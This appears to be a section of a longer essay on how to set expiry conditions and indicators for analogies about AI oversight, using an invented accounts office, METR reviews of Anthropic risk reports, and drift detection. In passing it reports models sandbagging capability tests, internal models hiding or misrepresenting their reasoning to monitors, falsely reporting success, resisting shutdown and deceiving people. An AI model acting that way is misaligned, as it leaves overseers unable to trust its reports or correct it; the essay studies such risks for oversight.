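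Sometimes an AI still can't do something, but tests can no longer show that it can't. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of automated research had become too easy to show what Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The staff may have been right about the model, but their opinion was weaker evidence of its limits than a failed test would have been.

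Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the models it had on July 15. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

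The conclusion rests mainly on limited capability, so every more capable model needs a new assessment. The review is therefore poor evidence about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after July 15. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If the conclusion rested mainly on safeguards, it could still hold for a more capable model, provided the safeguards still worked.

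Dewar and colleagues wrote that the main challenge with signposts is making sure they are unambiguous and don't come from a deliberate attempt to mislead. AI companies have trouble with both. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic would start to worry about self-improving AI once progress was twice as fast as it had been before AI sped it up. Anthropic said its models hadn't reached that threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's evaluators, who had access to extensive non-public data, thought the July models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic and METR could disagree even after seeing much of the same evidence, because nobody can observe how fast research would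 have gone without AI.

Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous report. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, but it should keep the old wording next to the new wording so that readers can check whether its models would have crossed the old threshold.

The Army had to worry that an enemy might fake a signpost, but an AI model might fake one itself. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people give capable models more to do. METR disagreed, because a misaligned model might have an incentive to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. If an expiry condition depends on a model's test scores, its reliability depends on how well the tests detect this pretence.

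### A record for the spreadsheet argument

These practices suggest what to write down about an analogy. The record below is an example for the analogy between spreadsheets and AI assistants. The office and its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Spreadsheets in an accounts office, where a clerk who knows roughly what a figure should be sees it before anyone acts on it |
| Target systems and setting | One named version of a chat assistant that drafts supplier payments for the same office and can't send money |
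| Conclusion | The office catches most of the assistant's errors before it pays anyone |
| Background fact | Clerks compare at least 80 percent of the drafts with the original orders |
| Evidence and its date | In November 2026, computer logs showed that clerks opened the order for 96 percent of drafts |
| Expiry condition | The share falls below 80 percent in any month, or the assistant gains the power to pay without approval |
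| Next review | June 30, 2027, or when the supplier replaces the model, if that happens sooner |
| What to believe after a lapse | Spreadsheets no longer support the conclusion, but checking software may still catch most errors, so give it a 40 percent chance until someone measures |

The 80 percent threshold here is arbitrary, and choosing such thresholds well is a separate problem. But even a poor threshold the office wrote down in November is better than one the manager makes up in June, when she already knows the result and may not want to hire another clerk.

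The record covers only one conclusion, so the manager needs a second record if she also uses the spreadsheet analogy to argue that no clerks will lose their jobs because of the assistant.

The date of the evidence also shows which past decisions to re-examine. Suppose the June review finds that the clerks have stopped opening the orders, and nobody has kept the logs since November. The office should then recheck payments from December onwards, because the clerks could have stopped at any time after the logs ended.

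Filling in the record may show that the office doesn't need the analogy. The manager could slip 50 wrong drafts into the queue and count how many the clerks stop. She would then have direct evidence of how often the clerks catch the assistant's errors, and would no longer need the comparison with spreadsheets. The comparison is more useful before the office has bought the assistant, when there is nothing to measure. Even then, the manager would know from the record what to start measuring on the first day.

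### How far to lower one's confidence

The manager will rarely be certain that the background fact has lapsed. Clerks who open an order may not read it, for example, so the logs leave some doubt even at 96 percent. Probability theory shows how doubt about the fact should affect the conclusion. Let F be the background fact and Q the conclusion, and write P(Q|F) for the chance that Q is true if F is. Then

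P(Q) = P(Q|F) × P(F) + P(Q|not F) × (1 − P(F))

Suppose the manager thinks the conclusion has a 90 percent chance of being true if the clerks compare the drafts with the orders, and 40 percent if they don't. In November she is 95 percent sure that they do, so

P(Q) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.875

By the spring the office is much busier, and she is only 60 percent sure. Now

P(Q) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70

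Her confidence in the fact has dropped by 35 points and her confidence in the conclusion by 17.5. The second drop is half the first because the difference between 0.9 and 0.4, which measures how heavily the conclusion depends on the fact, is 0.5. In an office without checking software, the 0.4 might be 0.1, and the same change of mind about the clerks would lower her confidence in the conclusion from 86 percent to 58.

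If the manager became certain that the clerks had stopped, her confidence in the conclusion would still be 40 percent. The lapse would weaken the support for the conclusion without being evidence that it is false, which Pollock calls undercutting rather than rebutting.

If she wants to be at least 75 percent sure that the office catches most errors, she needs to be at least 70 percent sure about the clerks.

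The calculation assumes that 0.9 and 0.4 stay the same while the manager's view of the clerks changes, but they may not. If the clerks stopped opening the orders because the checking software had already caught everything, 40 percent is too low. If they stopped because the assistant had started drafting kinds of payment that nobody in the office understood, 40 percent may be too high. The formula keeps her beliefs consistent, but she still has to find sensible values for it.

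### Calendar dates and conditions

A calendar date needs no monitoring, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But the facts may change long before or long after it. Legislators can also move the date, as Congress did with Washington's rent law. A condition follows the facts more closely, but somebody has to keep measuring, and people can disagree about the result, as Anthropic and METR did.

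The office's record uses both an expiry condition and a review date. The manager withdraws the analogy if the condition occurs. On June 30 she has to review the evidence again even if nothing seems wrong, but the analogy doesn't expire just because that date has arrived.

She can get a review date from the formula if she is willing to guess how fast the fact might lapse. Suppose she thinks there is a 4 percent chance each month that the clerks will stop comparing drafts with orders. If she starts at 95 percent and learns nothing more, her confidence after n months is

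P(F) = 0.95 × 0.96ⁿ

This falls to 70 percent, the lowest level she can accept, after about seven and a half months. The date in the record, the end of June, is seven months after her November evidence, so it is about right.

A fixed interval can also cover very different amounts of change. Washington's rent law was first meant to last two years. In that time, AI's time horizon would grow about elevenfold if it doubled every seven months, and about a hundredfold if it doubled every 3.6 months. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. At the faster rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports, so a reassuring finding about limited capability could be well out of date before the next one appears.

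### When could a model do a month's work?

Someone could plan to re-examine an analogy when AI reaches a certain capability, rather than on a calendar date. The condition might be that AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a month. They may still want to know roughly when AI will reach that point.

The longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models, at a 50 percent success rate, was 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The number of doublings from one to the other is

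log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a public model would take about 9.5 months to reach a one-month horizon, getting there around September 2027. At METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling for the period since 2019, it would take about 18 months, until late spring 2028.

If the true horizon today were 13.5 hours rather than 27, the date would be one doubling later, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate. The choice between the two doubling times matters more, changing the date by about nine months. Both dates also assume that the trend holds for tasks much longer than most of those METR has used.

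A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most work, and a higher standard makes the date much later. If success falls with task length as in METR's curve with b equal to 1, a model would need a 50 percent horizon of 99 months to succeed on 99 percent of month-long tasks. Reaching that from a one-month horizon would take 6.6 more doublings, or two more years at the faster rate.

Even that wouldn't give a date for the end of human review, because the calculation is about what a model can do, while review depends on what people do, how much mistakes harm them and what the law requires. Review can lapse much sooner, as it has for many users of Claude Code, or last much longer, as it has in airline cockpits.

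Longer task horizons might even make review more valuable for a while. If a model fails half of its month-long tasks, a firm has good reason to check the work along the way, because a failure that nobody notices until the end could waste a month.

So the office's record should list a one-month horizon under "next review", as another event after which the manager should check her logs again. The expiry condition should still depend on whether the clerks open the orders.

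## Which observable changes would show that a fact has lapsed?

The manager who logs whether her clerks open the orders is tracking one fact in one office. A union or ministry that argues by comparing AI to spreadsheets or electricity is making claims about thousands of workplaces, so it needs indicators that many people can collect. An indicator is a measured quantity that, when it changes, gives evidence that a background fact is lapsing.

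Some indicators change before the fact lapses. If each clerk has twice as many drafts to check, for example, careful checking may soon stop. Other indicators measure the fact itself, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that the clerks catch. The last indicators to appear are consequences, such as suppliers complaining about wrong payments. Early indicators leave time to respond, but they raise more false alarms, because a busy clerk may go on checking carefully. Consequences are harder to dispute, but they appear only after the wrong payments have been made.

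### Nine indicators

For each of the three facts, the table gives one indicator that should change before the fact lapses, one that should change as it lapses and one that should change afterwards. The thresholds are untested proposals, except for the alarm rule for unapproved actions, which comes from *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004).

| Fact and timing | Indicator | Data source | Threshold and reason (proposed unless marked) | Likely false alarm |
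|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-like use, early | Share of agents allowed to change files, send messages or spend money without asking | Permission settings | Half, because the typical agent could then act alone | The agents work only on test copies |
| Tool-like use, simultaneous | Share of actions taken without approval | Audit of agent logs | Alarm level of the Drift Detection Method (published rule), which compares an office with its own best record | The office has exempted harmless actions, such as opening a file |
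| Tool-like use, late | Share of finished tasks that nobody requested | Task records | A quarter, because a claim about people using a tool then misses too much of the work | Routine reports that someone scheduled long ago |
| Human review, early | Drafts per hour of reviewers' time | Workflow logs | Double the level at the last test of reviewers, because they then have half the time per draft | The drafts have become shorter |
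| Human review, simultaneous | Share of planted errors that reviewers stop | Regular tests with 50 planted errors | Fewer than 25 stopped, because reviewers as good as people checking spreadsheets would rarely do so badly | The planted errors were harder than real ones |
| Human review, late | Share of known errors found only after they took effect | Refunds, corrections and incident reports | Half, because review then misses most of the errors that anyone finds | Staff have just searched through old cases |
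| Slow adoption, early | Firms' use of AI, minus the use they predicted six months earlier | Business surveys | Five percentage points, twice in a row, because one surprise may be chance | The survey's wording has changed |
| Slow adoption, simultaneous | Time from a model's release to reorganized work | The same firms, surveyed repeatedly | Half of all firms within two years, because a worker on a two-year course would finish too late | Managers count minor changes as reorganization |
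| Slow adoption, late | Pay and hours in jobs exposed to AI, compared with similar jobs | Payroll and tax records | A 2 percent fall within a year, because the Danish study of chatbots could rule out an average effect larger than that | A recession hits the exposed jobs harder |

The threshold of 25 planted errors is based on Panko's students, who found 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet. Equally good reviewers would stop 31 or 32 out of 50 on average, and fewer than 25 only about 2 percent of the time.

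The threshold for reorganized work counts all the firms in the survey, because an average over only those that have finished would understate how long reorganization takes. Suppose ten firms eventually reorganize around a model released in January, two of them after six months and eight after three years. The average is two and a half years. But in a survey taken that December, only the two quick firms would have finished, and their average would be six months.

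### What others propose to watch

In slides on how AI spreads, Narayanan matches a type of measurement to each stage. Benchmarks measure new methods, uplift studies measure how much a product helps its users, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure how organizations adapt. If adoption were no longer slow, these measurements would show it in roughly that order. A rising benchmark score is a very weak early sign, because a model can go unused for years.

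Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, concentrate on the first two stages. For 2026, they said they would track uplift in AI research, coding time horizons, other benchmarks, and the revenues and valuations of AI companies. Estimates of uplift can depend heavily on how it is measured. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported in a survey that AI made their coding about twice as fast. The tools and the people were different, but the trial also timed the programmers, whereas the survey asked staff for their impressions.

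Combining indicators into one score also requires choosing how to weight them. Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of about 65 percent of the predicted pace comes from averaging categories of predictions, which gives 58 to 66 percent depending on the kind of average. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They used categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they didn't want to count so heavily. That is reasonable, but someone who had promised to change their mind at 70 percent would have done so only if the individual predictions were averaged.

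Forecasts make even worse thresholds. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He should change his forecast when the evidence changes, but the milestone is also hard to observe directly. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so people will have to infer from other measurements that AI has reached the milestone.

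The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, suggests that policymakers monitor three things that could show whether AI adoption is still slow: adoption rates, jobs and wages by occupation, and the skills employers ask for. Adoption rates are much like the survey measures in the table, and jobs and wages are late indicators. The skills employers ask for might change earlier, because a firm that plans to reorganize may advertise for different people before it does so.

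The report's four scenarios for 2030 are also useful for judging tool-like use. They were developed with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and differ in how much human support AI needs. If progress stalls, people still have to write detailed prompts, supply context and review the output. If it continues, AI does month-long professional tasks from high-level directions. If it accelerates, AI pursues broad goals and revises them itself. An office could classify its own agents this way by recording what people had to supply for each finished task. In its discussion of losing control of AI, the report separates what a system is authorized to do from what it can reach and how important the connected systems are. Permission settings cover only authorization. The table's first row would not distinguish an agent that edits a holiday calendar without asking from one that adjusts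 a power grid without asking.

Some company safety frameworks come closest to expiry conditions. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and several contain if-then commitments, which require the company to add named protections if a model reaches a named capability. But these commitments depend on what the model can do, not on whether people still review its output.

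In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that would signal a loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators include deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. All seven have already appeared somewhere, so a yes-or-no list would no longer help. The warning levels instead depend on where and how often the behaviour occurs. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 a consistent pattern across several uses. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

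The same levels would suit human review. Experiments in which radiologists follow bad advice would be level 1, one firm paying a false invoice would be level 2, and the same failure at many firms would be level 3. Level 4 is harder to apply because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list four criteria (widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm) but don't make clear whether meeting one is enough.

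The people who disagree most about AI's future have not yet agreed on a test that would show who is right. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors wrote that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book London by accident, while an AI might book nothing and then report success. Booking a flight would be a good test of whether people still need to check AI's work, but it can't show which side is right, because both allow for failure. They said they were still working together on measurements that could.

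None of these lists includes the share of errors that human reviewers stop, although many arguments about AI depend on it. Benchmarks and job statistics already exist, but to measure this share, somebody has to plant errors and count how many the reviewers stop.

### How far an alarm should change anyone's mind

Any indicator will sometimes sound a false alarm and sometimes miss a real lapse. Suppose human review has lapsed in 20 of 100 similar offices. An alarm sounds in 80 percent of the offices where it has lapsed and in 10 percent of the others. That makes 16 true alarms and eight false ones, so the probability that review has lapsed in an office with an alarm is

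0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

Of the 76 offices without an alarm, review has lapsed in four. Silence therefore lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.05.

The manager can put these results into her earlier calculation, in which the office has a 90 percent chance of catching most errors if the clerks still check the drafts and a 40 percent chance if they don't. Before looking at the indicator, she is 80 percent sure that the clerks still check the drafts and equally sure of her conclusion that the office catches most errors. An alarm lowers her confidence in the conclusion to about 57 percent, well below the 75 percent she needs, and the absence of an alarm raises it to about 87 percent.

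The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the alarm. If review had lapsed in only two offices in 100, the same alarm would raise the probability of a lapse to 14 percent, so most alarms would be false. A 14 percent chance would still justify spending a day planting errors to test whether review had lapsed, but it probably wouldn't justify cancelling the contract for the AI system.

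A second alarm adds little if both come from the same faulty log, but it helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. If the planted-error test and the refund records are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, alarms from both raise the probability that the fact has lapsed from 20 percent to about 94 percent.

The 80 and 10 percent are invented. Real values will be hard to find because they would have to come from offices where people later established whether review had lapsed, and few offices keep such records. Until more do, the manager can try a range of values and see whether her decision changes.

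### A rule for sounding the alarm

If 5 percent of an agent's actions lacked approval last month and 6 percent do this month, the rise may be due to chance. The Drift Detection Method is a simple way to decide when a rise is too large to be due to chance. Gama and colleagues designed it for software that learns from a stream of examples. The error rate of such software should stay level or fall unless the task changes. The method works on any yes-or-no record, so an auditor can count each unapproved action as an error.

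After each new case, the auditor works out the rate p so far and its standard deviation s, which measures how much p would vary by chance. With n cases,

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

She also keeps the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, called p_min and s_min. These are the best record so far. The method gives a warning when

p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

and sounds the alarm when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

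If the rate reaches the warning level and then falls back, the warning counts as false and the method continues as before. If the rate goes on to reach the alarm level, the method uses the time of the warning as an estimate of when the change began and discards everything older.

Suppose an agent that updates supplier records is supposed to ask for approval before each change, but 20 of its first 400 changes lacked approval. If that is the lowest rate so far, p_min is 5 percent and s_min is about 1.1 percentage points. The warning level is then about 7.2 percent and the alarm level about 8.3 percent.

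Suppose staff start approving changes without proper review, and the true rate jumps to 12 percent. On average, the warning comes after about 73 more changes and the alarm after about 183. The auditor should recheck the changes made since the warning and perhaps the hundred before it, because the rate rose before the warning came.

Gama and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they knew when the task changed. In one test the correct answers suddenly reversed, and a neural network using the method ended with an error rate of 2 percent, compared with 49 percent without it. In a test with gradual changes, the method lowered the network's error rate only from 23.3 to 22.5 percent, though it cut another learning program's errors by nearly half. On census data collected at a single time, where nothing should have changed, the method detected no change. Supervision often declines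 gradually, so the method would probably work less well in an office than it did in the sudden-reversal test.

The method also depends on assumptions that can easily fail in an office. It needs more than about 30 cases, and it assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to contain an error. But agents act in sessions, and a user who turns approval off does so for the whole session. If the 400 changes came in 40 sessions of ten, each entirely approved or entirely unapproved, they reflect only 40 independent decisions. The warning level should then be about 12 percent and the alarm level about 15 percent. An auditor who used 7.2 and 8.3 percent would get many false alarms.

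A long record makes the method slower, because p is an average over everything since the start. If the jump to 12 percent came after 4,000 changes at 5 percent, the alarm would come about 440 changes after the jump instead of 183. Averaging only the last few hundred changes would detect the jump sooner, but the average would be noisier.

Finally, the method detects changes in the rate, but an analogy usually holds only while the rate stays below some level. The alarm may never go off in an office where 60 percent of actions have lacked approval since the first day. It might also go off over a rise too small to matter if an office has ten million recorded actions. The auditor therefore also needs a fixed limit on the rate, based on what the analogy requires.

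### Slow surveys and saturated tests

Surveys reveal a lapse only after a delay. If a survey runs every six months and takes two months to publish, news of a lapse arrives five months late on average and eight months late at worst. Even a careful summary of the evidence can be late because it takes so long to write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February and covers evidence from before December 2025. Its doubling time for time horizons, seven months, is about twice METR's latest estimate.

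Tests of AI systems are faster but eventually stop being informative, as Anthropic's tests of automated research did. The joint statement says that by 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. An indicator based on those scores would then stop registering further progress, perhaps when it is needed most.

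Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after receiving information that high scores would lead to restrictions. Planted-error tests partly avoid this problem because they test the human reviewers, who have different reasons to behave well when watched.

### Data that companies control

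Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of the best evidence on how people use agents, and they can stop publishing it or change how they count. Outsiders can sometimes build an indicator without the companies' help. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributor-days included work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. No engineer could do that much alone in a day, so the rise is consistent with growing help from AI.

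Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The public code also doesn't show whether anyone read the changes carefully. But anyone can repeat the analysis next year, even without OpenAI's approval.

Who collects the data matters less if people are judged by it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. If the manager pays clerks a bonus for opening 80 percent of the orders, they can open an order and close it a second later. A software company that must report a high approval rate can put 50 actions behind a single button, so that one careless click counts as 50 approvals. Planted errors are harder to game because a clerk has to find them. But clerks may learn what planted errors look like, so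 the manager should copy them from real mistakes and change them often. She should also keep at least one indicator that doesn't affect anyone's pay.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen sources, and many of their colleagues doubt that these models can be released safely. The companies' staff and other researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

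An unreleased model hardly matters to the accounts office yet, because the clerks can't use it. But if a company held back a model for a year while the trend continued, its customers could see time horizons grow about tenfold on the day it was released. Indicators that depend on gradual change would give the office no warning, so a major release should itself trigger a review.

Unreleased models already matter to arguments about accidents. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. If reviewers rely on that account, their approval rate is weak evidence of what they would have approved had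 they known more.

Companies could narrow the gap by publishing the same indicators for their best internal models as for public ones. The joint statement supports something close to this. Both camps want companies to quickly share information about the latest capabilities, safeguards and incidents with outsiders, because they think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

Until companies do so, a lack of change in public indicators is weaker evidence that a fact still holds. In the example of the 100 offices, the alarm caught 80 percent of lapses, and its silence lowered the probability of a lapse from 20 percent to 5. If half of the lapses it used to catch now happen where outsiders can't see them, its silence lowers the probability only to about 14 percent.
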